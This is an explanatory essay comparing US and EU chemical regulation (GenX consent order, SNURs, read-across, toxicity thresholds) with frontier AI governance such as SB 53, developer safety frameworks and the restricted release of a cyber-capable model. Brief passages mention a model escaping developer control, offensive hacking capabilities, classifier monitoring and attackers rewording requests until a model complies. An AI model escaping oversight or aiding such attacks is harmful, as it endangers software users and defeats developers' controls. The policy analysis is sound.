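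EPA thought the two new chemicals looked less toxic than PFOA, but it worried about how long they would persist and how widely companies might use them. It estimated that up to 20 workers might inhale vapours of one of the chemicals, typically 3.8 milligrams a day and 230 milligrams in the worst case. It concluded that it did not have enough information, that uncontrolled use might present an unreasonable risk, and that people and the environment might be substantially exposed. It then prohibited all commercial manufacture and use of both chemicals except under the conditions in the order.

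Several of these conditions protect workers. Anyone who might touch the chemicals has to wear impervious gloves, goggles and full-body protective clothing. Anyone who might inhale them needs a respirator, unless the company keeps the concentration in the air at or below 0.01 milligrams per cubic metre over an eight-hour day. EPA took that number from the recommended limit for a salt of PFOA, so that the replacement would compete with the older chemical on equal terms.

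Other conditions limit what the company may release and whom it may sell to. In its US operations, it must capture, destroy or recycle the chemicals from its wastewater and air emissions with an overall efficiency of 99%. It may sell the chemicals only to customers that do the same and give their own workers equivalent protection. Any polymers it sells that are made with the chemicals must contain less than 200 parts per billion of them as residue.

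To fill in the missing data, the order also requires the company to complete seven studies, including a two-year cancer study, before its total production passes certain volumes, which EPA blacked out in the published version. A further list, mostly of tests on how the chemicals break down in water and soil, has no deadline, but the order's restrictions remain until EPA changes or revokes them based on the results or other relevant evidence. A company that finds the restrictions expensive can pay for the studies and ask for relief. If valid results point to an unreasonable risk despite the order, EPA can demand further measures, and the company has two weeks to comply or stop, or four weeks to contest the finding.

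An order binds only the company that filed the notice, so EPA generally follows it with a significant new use rule (SNUR), which applies to every company (*Actions under TSCA Section 5*). Under EPA's *Significant New Use Rules on Certain Chemical Substances (25-1.5e)* (2026), for example, any manufacture, use or disposal that departs from the underlying order counts as a significant new use. A company planning such a use has to notify EPA at least 90 days ahead, pay a $37,000 fee if it is a large business, and wait for EPA to make a finding, as it would for a new chemical.

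Significant new use rules (SNURs) cover more than 1,000 chemicals, but EPA received between 7 and 23 significant new use notices a year from fiscal 2020 to 2024. Most companies may be staying within the limits, which is the purpose of the rules. Some may be exceeding them without telling anyone, and there is no way to tell how many from the number of notices.

EPA has sometimes used a SNUR instead of an order. In these cases, it found that a chemical was not likely to present an unreasonable risk in the uses the company intended, and wrote a SNUR to cover other uses that might be riskier. The Environmental Defense Fund (2020) argued that this was illegal because the law requires an order if any reasonably foreseen use may present an unreasonable risk. It also argued that the practice had greatly increased the number of approvals without conditions. Using an order can produce more information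 about a chemical, because it can require the first producer to run tests, while a SNUR requires only a notice, which may include no new data.

### Conditions that AI developers write for themselves

The nearest thing to a consent order in AI is a commitment of the form "if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place". The capability thresholds in developers' safety policies work this way. A developer doesn't have to know in advance when a model will reach a threshold, or burden weaker models with safeguards they don't need. In May 2024, 20 leading AI companies signed commitments of this kind at a summit in Seoul, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

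California made the practice a legal duty with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe the developer's thresholds for identifying capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the mitigations it applies. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists the kinds of conduct the law addresses: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; and a model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

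SB-53 also requires developers to publish a report before making a new frontier model available to others and to send assessments of catastrophic risk to California's Office of Emergency Services (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury (National Law Review).

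Much of this resembles new-chemical review, except that no agency does the EPA's job. The developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards and publishes the report online, and no official has to make a finding before release. The state can penalize a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for writing a weak one that covers the required subjects.

Supporters call the approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says it is meant to address an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in the wrong measures, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, and requires them to disclose the supporting evidence so that government bodies can check it. Lawmakers can then use what they learn to write better rules.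 The argument is close to the one for consent orders, but it relies more on later learning because the companies choose how strict the early conditions are. Some of the people who worked on the report have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

*California SB 53* (2025) states that it is intended to create more transparency, and acknowledges that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care.

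### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to offer to the general public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, attributes the decision largely to the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran from a public hacking benchmark, on all ten attempts at each. It also found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and turned many of them into working attacks. In an outside test, it completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours.

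Anthropic restricted access to the model instead of withholding it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names the first partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and says that more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access. The terms allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity. Access through Amazon's cloud service was limited to a list of approved organizations, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). The arrangement resembles DuPont's, which also had approved customers and restricted uses. It gave defenders a head start on fixing flaws, and far fewer people could misuse the model than if it had been open to everyone.

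Anthropic also monitored the partners' requests with classifiers, which are programs that sort requests automatically. The classifiers flagged clearly malicious work such as writing computer worms, risky work such as developing exploits, and everyday work such as searching for vulnerabilities. They did not block any of these requests, because defenders have legitimate reasons for much of this work. Anthropic planned to block the clearly malicious requests, and in many or most cases the risky ones, in any model with similar skills that it released to everyone. Its conditions therefore varied with exposure, as EPA's do.

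The evidence was incomplete on other dangers as well. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of if-then commitments, includes a threshold for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The company concluded that Mythos Preview fell short of it, but "with less confidence than for any prior model". The model did so well on formal tests that they no longer settled the question, so Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's impression, from daily use, that the model was not close to replacing senior researchers.

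Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that its decision not to make the model generally available did not stem from the requirements of its scaling policy. This complicates the argument for if-then commitments, because the best-known case of a developer restricting a dangerous model was a matter of judgement and was not required by the commitment written for such occasions. Anthropic could have decided otherwise, and could lift the restrictions when it chose. The restrictions also did not bind anyone else. When EPA limits one company's chemical, it generally extends the limits to competitors through a SNUR, but no agency had the job of applying Anthropic's restrictions to a rival with an equally capable model.

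### Whether anyone checks

A condition protects people only if companies keep to it, and the GenX order is an awkward example for anyone who favours conditions. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Toxic Substances Control Act Consent Orders Need Better Coordination* (2020), EPA checked compliance for the first eight years by reviewing what the manufacturer sent it. Inspectors first visited the North Carolina plant in 2017, after local media reported GenX in the Cape Fear River. The regional inspectors did not know the order existed until headquarters asked them to inspect the plant. EPA's enforcement office, which is responsible for inspections, had never reviewed or approved the order's terms.

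In 2019 EPA issued a notice accusing Chemours, which had taken over the order from DuPont in 2015, of failing to control its releases of GenX as the order required. *EPA Citation to Chemours Shows Enforcement Push Under TSCA*, by the law firm Smith, Gambrell & Russell, notes that such notices are relatively rare under TSCA. The case was settled in June 2026, seventeen years after the order. EPA's *Chemours Settlement Summary* (2026) puts the settlement's total cost at more than $450 million, including a civil penalty of $22.5 million that reflects the company's ability to pay. Most of the money will go to controlling pollution and supplying clean water, and much of the case concerns other laws and other plants. But the TSCA violations include breaches of the order's record-keeping rules and a premanufacture notice that left out relevant information, so EPA had incomplete information from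 the start of its review.

The order also exempts GenX that a plant produces only as a byproduct of making something else, so the same chemical could reach the same river from another process without violating the order.

A supporter of conditions can fairly answer that the main failure was in inspection. The 99% requirement was specific enough to check, and EPA had the power to punish a breach. EPA would still have needed inspectors if it had demanded all the data first, because a thoroughly tested chemical does harm if a factory releases too much of it. But the argument for deciding early assumes that the limits will hold while knowledge grows. When they fail, much depends on whether the damage is reversible, and it is hard to take a persistent chemical back out of a river or recall an AI model that people have downloaded.

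A model that stays on its developer's servers is easier to control than a chemical plant, at least for the developer. But outsiders have to rely on what the developer reports, much as EPA relied on DuPont and Chemours before 2017.

SB 53 has already produced a dispute of this kind. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and therefore the law, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026). Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged breach was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office would say only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. A violation can cost a developer up to $1 million.

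An independent auditor could settle such disputes more easily than a watchdog that sees only what the company publishes. California's legislators added mandatory outside audits to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed them before passing it, CSIS reports, so a developer only has to disclose whether it used outside evaluators. Illinois has since approved a similar bill, S.B. 315, that requires outside review.

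## The case against treating AI models like chemicals

A regulator has to know what product it is judging, what harm to look for and who is making the product, whether it demands data before a sale or allows the sale on conditions. Critics of the comparison with chemicals doubt that an AI regulator could know these things well enough. A chemical has the same structure in every drum and tends to affect the liver in much the same way whoever swallows it, but a model's behaviour depends on what people ask it, what software they connect it to and how they have altered it. If chemical review depends on features that AI models lack, copying it would cause delay and a false sense of security without making anyone much safer.

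Some of the critics' objections concern evidence and others concern law and politics, so an answer to one may leave the rest untouched.

### What approval regulation depends on

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking a step, such as selling a product, and uses the results to decide whether to allow it. This veto gives firms a reason to test more than they otherwise would. A drug company also wants to stay on good terms with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) because it has new products on the way.

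Neither chemical system quite fits this definition. EPA can block a new chemical but does not require a minimum set of tests. REACH does require tests, but permission to sell the chemical does not depend on the results. An argument against an FDA for AI therefore does not necessarily apply to chemical-style review.

Drug approval works partly because the FDA reviews a particular molecule from a known company. The agency knows which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can use large trials to estimate how often they occur. Companies have to register the drugs they are studying, so trials are hard to hide. Unapproved drugs are also hard to sell because insurers pay only for recognized products. Carpenter and Ezell think frontier AI fits this pattern poorly in four ways.

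One difficulty is defining the product. A customer can train a model further or build it into other software. Either may change how dangerous the model is, and it is unclear when the result counts as a new product. Regulators would also struggle to pool evidence, because they may learn little about one version from an incident with another. Even an unreleased model is a concern because a thief could use it, whereas a failed drug usually sits harmlessly on a shelf.

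Another problem is what the economist Frank Knight called uncertainty, where people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. With AI, people may not even be able to complete the list. Red teamers tend to look for harms that somebody has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

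The risks may also spread from one system or country to another. Many products can run on the same flawed model, and a laboratory in a country with weak rules can build a model that affects people everywhere else. Carpenter and Ezell therefore consider international agreement on minimum rules far more important for AI than for drugs.

Finally, many organizations share the work. The company that deploys a model is often not the one that trained it, and may lack the expertise or access to test it properly. A regulator might see the original model but not the modified one, or a laboratory but not all of its tests. Large training runs are easier to detect because they need big data centers whose operators can notice them.

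Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles to approval regulation for AI are the difficulty of enforcing rigorous tests and restrictions and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They do not think these obstacles make it impossible. US drug law developed gradually, beginning in 1906 without a veto over new drugs, and Congress did not require proof of effectiveness until 1962. But they acknowledge that learning by experience is a poor plan if the worst harms are hard to recover from.

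### Which of these problems chemical regulators share

Defining the product is much easier for chemicals than for AI models. A company that changes the molecule generally has a new chemical and must file a new notice. Nobody has an equally clear rule for when a modified AI model counts as a new one.

Chemical regulators face much of the same uncertainty as AI evaluators. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026) argues that a drug's risks are "bounded and measurable" because its chemical properties are fixed, whereas a model can behave in countless ways. That may be true of a drug that has been through clinical trials, but most new industrial chemicals reach EPA with little or no toxicity data, and even after the GenX studies, experts' estimates of the safe dose differed a hundredfold. In this respect, chemical review is closer to AI evaluation than drug approval is, although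 toxicologists at least have a standard list of harms to check.

Anyone who has a model's files can copy them at almost no cost, while someone has to manufacture every kilogram of a chemical. Chemicals can also spread once they are made, as they did into drinking water from the Cape Fear River.

Chemical regulators also have trouble observing production, as the late inspection of the GenX plant showed. Drug regulators have similar problems once a product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run further studies. Poor visibility justifies paying for inspectors, but regulators of chemicals and drugs do useful work despite it, so it is a weak reason to give up on reviewing AI models.

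### Models and free speech

Unlike solvents, AI models are tools people use to learn, write and express opinions. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that a drug-style approval process for such a tool sounds like an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get government permission before speaking. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) gives the example of former national security officials, who must submit their books for review before publication. Even that narrow rule has led to years of disputes over delays and restrictions on legitimate speech.

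US courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects AI models. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect it to cover training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because these are instructions to a machine. Text that a person produces with a model would probably count as that person's speech. EFF, the digital rights group that challenged export controls on encryption software in the 1990s, argues that restricting access to models raises the same constitutional concerns as those controls did.

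Whether a model's output is speech came up in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager who had been using a chatbot. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. According to FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the judge refused, saying that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. *The Listener's First Amendment* explains that she did allow the company to assert its users' speech rights. The case settled in January 2026 with that question still open.

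Mark and Scher, who favour restricting dangerous models, think a licensing system could survive a legal challenge. If a court treated licensing as a restraint on speech, the law would need to provide clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and the government would have to justify any refusal. That last requirement is a problem for people who want developers to prove their models are safe. EPA's average review of about 500 days would also be hard to defend as prompt. A court might waive these safeguards if it decided the tests were neutral about the content of a model's output. The speech objection limits how a government could review models, but probably does not rule out review.

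### People who want to cause harm

EPA estimates how much of a chemical workers inhale unintentionally, but some people deliberately try to get harmful answers from AI models. They can keep rewording a request until the model complies, and then tell others what worked. A low average rate of harmful answers is weak evidence of safety if attackers can find the exceptions. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, treats deliberate misuse as one of three main kinds of risk from frontier models.

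People misuse chemicals too, but governments deal with poisoners and bomb-makers mostly through other laws. New-chemical review therefore offers little guidance on adversaries who study safeguards to get past them, and this is one of the strongest objections to the comparison. Limiting exposure can still help, because an attacker cannot easily misuse a model that only vetted companies can reach. That was part of the reasoning behind the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview.

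A review before release can also miss dangers inside the company. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in comments reproduced by Encode, points out that many of the most worrying risks come from how developers use their own models. A barrier to release would not reduce those risks, and outside experts would have to wait longer to examine the model.

### Delay, large firms and official discretion

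Every review takes time, and people can die because of the delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* uses the example of propranolol, a beta blocker. The FDA first approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. By some estimates, delays to this and related drugs led to thousands of deaths a year. The public blames officials for a drug that does harm, but rarely for deaths that an earlier approval would have prevented, so officials have reason to be too cautious.

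The same article contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that an AI model often lasts. The comparison exaggerates the problem, since the drug figure starts at discovery and includes years of research. But even EPA's 500 days is longer than many models last.

Lyons adds that large companies can afford compliance more easily than start-ups can, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for federal licensing in 2023. Lawmakers can reduce large companies' advantage by exempting smaller firms, as REACH does with its tonnage bands. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the FRONTIER Act's annual audit would apply only to developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Carpenter and Ezell's analysis suggests a trade-off, though, because an industry of a few large firms is easier to regulate.

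Critics on the left and the right also fear how officials might use the power to delay a release. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argues that a vetting agency would probably be captured by industry or used to punish companies that are out of political favour. Londoño considers the arrangement that developed around Executive Order 14409 even worse, because outsiders do not know what made Anthropic's models too dangerous in June or safe enough afterwards.

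The legal basis for suspending those models was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that the Commerce Department cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in particular countries, including Russia and China. But the department's directive covered foreign nationals everywhere and did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, worries that officials could secretly give one political party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other.

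A new law would not necessarily solve this. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the proposed Ban Superintelligence Act would give a single cabinet secretary complete authority to define the "advanced" AI that needs a permit.

The discretion objection is strong against secret standards and improvised powers, but much weaker against a law like TSCA, which limits what EPA can decide and lets companies challenge it in court. Londoño partly concedes this, calling FDA-style approval "deeply flawed" but acknowledging that it at least requires technical grounds and offers due process. Londoño wants Congress to set up a system limited to significant risks, with public reasons and a right of appeal, and later argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026) that a federal law could help if it replaced the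 patchwork of state rules. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and judicial review.

### What the critics would do instead

In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) favors applying existing law to AI in each industry by default, so that a health regulator, for example, would handle AI in medicine. This approach suits products with a definite use, but it helps less with a general-purpose model that can break into computers, because that ability doesn't belong to any one industry.

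Lyons would rely on developers to police themselves and on lawsuits to punish those who fail, and notes that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview without a government mandate. An advantage of liability is that nobody has to predict a model's dangers in advance. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, call liability "well-suited to conditions of uncertainty", provided the law sets its scope correctly. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes letting developers volunteer for certification by private bodies that the government oversees, in return for protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Weil and Arnold consider such protections a risky bet.

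But lawsuits come after the harm, and a company can pay only what it has. A catastrophe could cost far more than any developer is worth. Liability also doesn't avoid the free speech problem, since *Garcia* was a liability case.

Monitoring models after release is another option. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes how California, New York and Illinois have built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Carpenter and Ezell point out that approval regulation coexists with liability and other tools in many fields, so lawmakers can combine them. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that a Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

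### The reply from environmental health

The main reply to these critics is that chemical regulators have long faced the problem they describe, having to decide while the science is immature. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* (2026) makes this case from the history of regulating chemicals and radiation. In the 1970s, laboratories became able to detect substances at parts per billion, and researchers began to suspect that low doses could cause cancer. US agencies drew very different estimates of risk from the same studies because they assumed different ways of extrapolating from high doses to low ones. Companies and campaign groups sued, and public confidence in the agencies fell.

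The National Research Council's 1983 report responded to that crisis. It let people see whether they disagreed about the evidence, the assumptions used to fill gaps in it, or how much risk to accept, though it left the scientific questions unsettled. The essay argues that AI policy needs to separate these issues too, because a developer who chooses the evaluation method may largely determine whether a model appears fit for release.

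The essay also acknowledges that such arrangements are fragile. US radiation rules have long been based on the assumption that any dose, however small, adds some risk of cancer. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider that assumption, without citing new evidence. More recently, EPA's deputy administrator told staff to stop using the program that had assessed the hazards of individual chemicals for nearly forty years. Whoever controls the default assumptions can largely control the conclusions, so chemical regulation itself gives some support to the critics' worry about discretion.

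The essay concedes that the comparison has several limits. The set of chemicals is "reasonably finite" and the physics of radiation does not change, whereas new models keep appearing and a small change to a model can alter how safe it is. Restrictions on AI also affect free expression in a way that restrictions on industrial chemicals do not. The essay accepts that these differences complicate copying the whole system, and recommends learning from how regulators handled uncertain measurements.

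That is a persuasive answer to anyone who thinks chemical regulation offers no lessons, but it doesn't show that a review before release would work for AI. Much of the essay concerns harms that build up slowly, such as those from a hiring system that keeps ranking some applicants lower. A model that could help someone attack a power grid is different because the first serious harm might be very large.

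### Where the three positions part

The disagreement between people who want the producer's data first, people who would decide early with conditions, and people who reject the chemical model comes down largely to four questions:

- Does similarity predict danger? Read-across assumes that it does for chemicals. An early decision about a new AI model would be easier to defend if its relatives' test results were a good guide, but the critics expect small changes to make large differences.
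- Can a cheap measure trigger costly tests? REACH uses tonnage, and several AI proposals use training compute. A poor measure would miss dangerous models or burden harmless ones.
- Who should lose when the evidence is inconclusive? The producer could have to wait, or sell under limits, or the government could have to show danger before it intervenes. The choice depends partly on values, but also on how often each kind of mistake happens and how much harm it does.
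- Does a finding last? A decision made before release is worth much less if the product, or what people can do with it, soon changes.

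## Whether toxicity can be inferred from similar chemicals

A chemist can often tell much about a new molecule from its structure. For example, a group of atoms that reacts with DNA is a sign that the molecule may cause mutations. Molecules with similar structures often behave alike in the body and do similar harm, and read-across relies on this. The pattern has exceptions, and an assessor who has no test results for the new chemical may not notice one.

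### How an assessor reads across

*Guidance on the use of read‐across for chemical safety assessment* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2025) sets out the procedure for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). The assessor first decides what information is missing, what the answer will be used for, and how much uncertainty would be acceptable. Someone choosing which chemicals to test next can tolerate more uncertainty than someone deciding whether people can safely eat a food additive.

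Next, the assessor records the exact structure, impurities and physical properties of the untested chemical, called the target, along with anything known about how the body absorbs it, breaks it down and excretes it. The assessor enters these facts in a table called a data matrix, which will also hold the same facts about each analog, so that gaps are easy to see.

The assessor then searches databases for tested chemicals with similar structures. A common measure of similarity, the Tanimoto coefficient, is the number of structural features that two molecules share divided by the number that appear in either. If two molecules have 20 different features between them and share 12, the score is 0.6. Bennekou and colleagues warn against relying on such scores alone. Two molecules can share nearly all their features but differ in the one that causes toxicity.

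The assessor has to check that each candidate chemical is similar in the ways that matter for the harm in question, such as whether it acts on the body by the same mechanism and whether the body turns it into the same products. Toluene is benzene with one small group of atoms added. The body converts benzene into reactive compounds that damage bone marrow and can cause leukaemia. It converts most toluene into a harmless acid that leaves in the urine, because the added group is easy to oxidize. An assessor who went by structure alone might wrongly predict that toluene causes leukaemia.

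Physical properties matter too, since a chemical that barely passes through the skin or gut may do less harm than an analog that passes through easily. If a candidate analog differs too much from the target chemical, the assessor drops it and looks for another. Quick laboratory tests on cells can help show whether the target and its analogs have the same effects.

Once the analogs look sound, the assessor uses them to estimate the target's toxicity. With one analog, this usually means applying its test result to the target. With several, toxicity may follow a trend, such as rising with the length of a carbon chain, and the assessor can estimate where the target falls on it. Finally, the assessor reviews the earlier steps and states how uncertain each was. If the total uncertainty exceeds the level set at the start, the assessor needs more data or a test on the target itself.

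Bennekou and colleagues ask for a stronger justification when an assessor predicts that a chemical is harmless. Wrongly predicting harm leads to some unnecessary caution, whereas wrongly predicting safety can expose people to a toxic chemical.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a company wants to sell a new solvent that nobody has tested for long-term toxicity. An assessor finds a similar chemical, called an analog, that caused no observed harm in rats at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Engineers predict that workers will take in 0.2 milligrams per kilogram a day. The margin of exposure is the first dose divided by the second, or 250.

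Assessors commonly require a margin of at least 100. This allows a factor of ten in case people are more sensitive than rats, and another factor of ten because some people are more sensitive than others. The solvent's margin is 250, so it passes.

But suppose the solvent is five times as toxic as its analog. The dose that causes no observed harm is then 10 milligrams, the margin is 50, and the solvent fails. The original conclusion is correct only if the solvent is no more than 2.5 times as toxic as the analog. The usual factor of 100 does not allow for a poorly chosen analog.

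The assessor could add such an allowance by requiring a margin of, say, 1,000, which the solvent would not meet even on the original figures. The assessor could also limit exposure. If better ventilation halved the workers' intake to 0.1 milligrams, the margin would be 100 even if the solvent were five times as toxic as the analog. A third option is to test the solvent.

The starting figure of 50 milligrams may also be less reliable than it looks, because experts can interpret the same rat study very differently, as they did with GenX.

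### Categories and statistical models

EPA reviews so many notices that the same types of chemical recur. When its reviewers have seen enough similar chemicals, they can propose a category so that later reviews can draw on the earlier data and decisions. The first category covered acrylates and methacrylates, which companies use to make plastics and coatings. The latest version of EPA's *Chemical Categories Used to Review New Chemicals under TSCA*, dated August 2010, lists 56 categories.

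Categories once accounted for most of the chemicals that EPA restricted. EPA's *Chemical Categories Report*, an older web page, says that the agency took action on about 10% of notices. About seven or eight in ten of those notices were for chemicals in a category, and only the rest went through a full standard review.

Borotkanics and Locke (2017), in *EPAs methodology to inform TSCA pre-manufacturing notification decision-making*, looked at what EPA had relied on in 33 consent orders from 1999 to 2012. These were the only ones, out of 266 chemicals under consent orders, for which they could find the supporting analysis online. EPA used analogs or computer methods in two-thirds of the decisions. Sixteen of the 33 notices included no toxicity or environmental test data. The other 17 reported 142 test results, but only five of those notices included the original study reports, and only 39%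 of the results came with a statement that the tests had followed a recognized guideline. No one ran new tests to inform the decisions.

Statistical models do something similar to read-across but use many chemicals at once. A modeller takes a set of tested chemicals, called the training set, and fits an equation that relates their toxicity to their structure or physical properties. The idea is old. Danish EPA's *Report on the Advisory list for selfclassification of dangerous substances* traces it to the 1890s, when scientists found that a substance's power to anaesthetize aquatic animals depended on how much better it dissolved in oil than in water. Modern models often express this preference as log P, the logarithm of the ratio between a chemical's concentrations in octanol, an oily alcohol, and in water. A simple model for fish might be:

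log(toxicity) = a × log P + b

The modeller chooses *a* and *b* to fit the training set, then uses the equation to predict a new chemical's toxicity from its log P. This can work well because all chemicals have at least a mild anaesthetic effect when they build up in cell membranes, and log P predicts that build-up. But a chemical that also reacts with proteins or blocks an enzyme can be far more toxic than the equation predicts, so modellers fit separate equations for different classes of chemicals. A prediction for a chemical unlike anything in the training set is little better than a guess.

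EPA has built several of these tools and describes them on its website. Its ECOSAR program uses a decision tree to assign a chemical to a class, then applies that class's equations to predict toxicity to fish, invertebrates and aquatic plants. OncoLogic predicts cancer risk from rules that experts wrote about how particular structures cause tumours. The Analog Identification Methodology finds candidate analogs for a person to evaluate.

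### How ECHA judges a read-across case

Companies that register chemicals under REACH have strong reasons to use read-across. *Toward Good Read-Across Practice (GRAP) Guidance* (Ball, Cronin and colleagues, 2016) estimates that testing one substance for reproductive, developmental and medium-term toxicity would take more than 5,000 animals, counting the litters. About three-quarters of the dossiers considered in the paper used read-across for at least one endpoint. Read-across is still the most common alternative to a new test, according to the consultancy CIRS's summary of a report that ECHA published in June 2026.

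REACH sets a high standard for these cases. In a presentation on the legal conditions, ECHA explains that a read-across result must be good enough to use in the same way as the standard test result. For example, if the standard test doses animals for 90 days, the study of the analog must have lasted about as long or longer. ECHA's Board of Appeal ruled in 2014 that a company must show that the substances are structurally similar and likely to have similar properties, and explain how the similar properties follow from the similar structure (ECHA quotes the ruling in its guidance).

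In 2015 ECHA published its Read-Across Assessment Framework, which it calls the first systematic method for checking such cases. An assessor first works out which of several standard scenarios applies, based on whether the company used one analog or a whole category and why it expects the chemicals to behave alike. For example, the body might turn them all into the same compound, or they might be different compounds with the same effect. Each scenario has a list of points to examine, such as whether the structures are similar enough and whether the body absorbs the chemicals to the same degree. ECHA wrote the framework for its own assessors, but companies soon began to build their cases around it, according to *Mechanistic read-across comes of age* (2025).

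Many attempts to infer a chemical's toxicity from similar chemicals, known as read-across, fail. Ball and colleagues, several of whom worked for chemical companies, reviewed the 524 final decisions from compliance checks that ECHA had published by July 2015. Read-across came up in 107 of them, and ECHA appears to have accepted it in only one or two. These figures exaggerate the failure rate because ECHA tends to choose dossiers that look deficient. It had also closed more than half of its checks without a final decision, perhaps in some cases because the read-across was sound.

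Companies did much better when they offered to do some testing. Read-across also came up in 81 decisions on testing proposals, typically where a company planned to test some members of a group and apply the results to the others. ECHA approved 50 of these at least in part.

EFSA (2025) lists common reasons for rejection in a presentation that draws on work by Ball and colleagues. Some are unrelated to whether the prediction is right, such as poor paperwork or a failure to identify the substances precisely enough. Precise identification matters because an impurity in an industrial product can be more toxic than the main ingredient. More fundamentally, companies may not explain convincingly why the chemicals should act alike, or may offer no data on how the body absorbs and breaks them down. Sometimes the study of the analog is too poor to support a prediction.

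When ECHA rejects a read-across argument in a compliance check, it asks for the missing data on each substance. A company that relied on one weak argument for a group of ten chemicals may therefore have to supply the missing data for all ten.

### A default limit for untested substances

When an assessor cannot find a good analog but knows that people take in very little of the substance, the assessor can use the threshold of toxicological concern. This is a daily intake below which the assessor can treat the risk as negligible without testing the substance itself. In effect, the assessor assumes that the substance is more toxic than most others of its general type and checks whether the intake would still be safe.

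Munro and colleagues worked out the usual limits in 1996 from animal studies of 613 chemicals, including drugs, pesticides, food ingredients and industrial compounds. For each chemical, they took the lowest no-effect dose, using the most sensitive species, sex and effect. If that dose came from a medium-term study, they divided it by three to allow for longer exposure, as *Guidance on the use of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern approach* (2019) explains. They then sorted the chemicals by structure into three classes of rising concern, called Cramer classes.

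Within each class, they found the fifth percentile, the dose that is higher than the no-effect doses of only 5% of the chemicals. They divided this by 100, the same factor as in the worked example, and multiplied by 60 kilograms for an adult's weight. *Developing an internal threshold of toxicological concern (iTTC)* gives the limits per kilogram of body weight, from which the other figures follow:

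| Cramer class | Chemicals | Fifth-percentile no-effect dose (mg/kg a day) | Divided by 100 (µg/kg a day) | For a 60 kg adult (µg a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (low concern) | 137 | 3 | 30 | 1,800 |
| II (medium) | 28 | 0.9 | 9 | 540 |
| III (high) | 448 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 90 |

The invented solvent would not qualify, because a 60-kilogram worker who took in 0.2 milligrams per kilogram a day would get 12,000 micrograms, more than six times the highest daily limit.

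About one chemical in twenty in the original data has a no-effect dose below the fifth percentile, so exposure at the limit would leave a margin of less than 100. This would not necessarily harm anyone, since a margin of 60 or 80 may be ample. The limit for class II is the least reliable, because the fifth percentile of its 28 values depends on the one or two most toxic chemicals.

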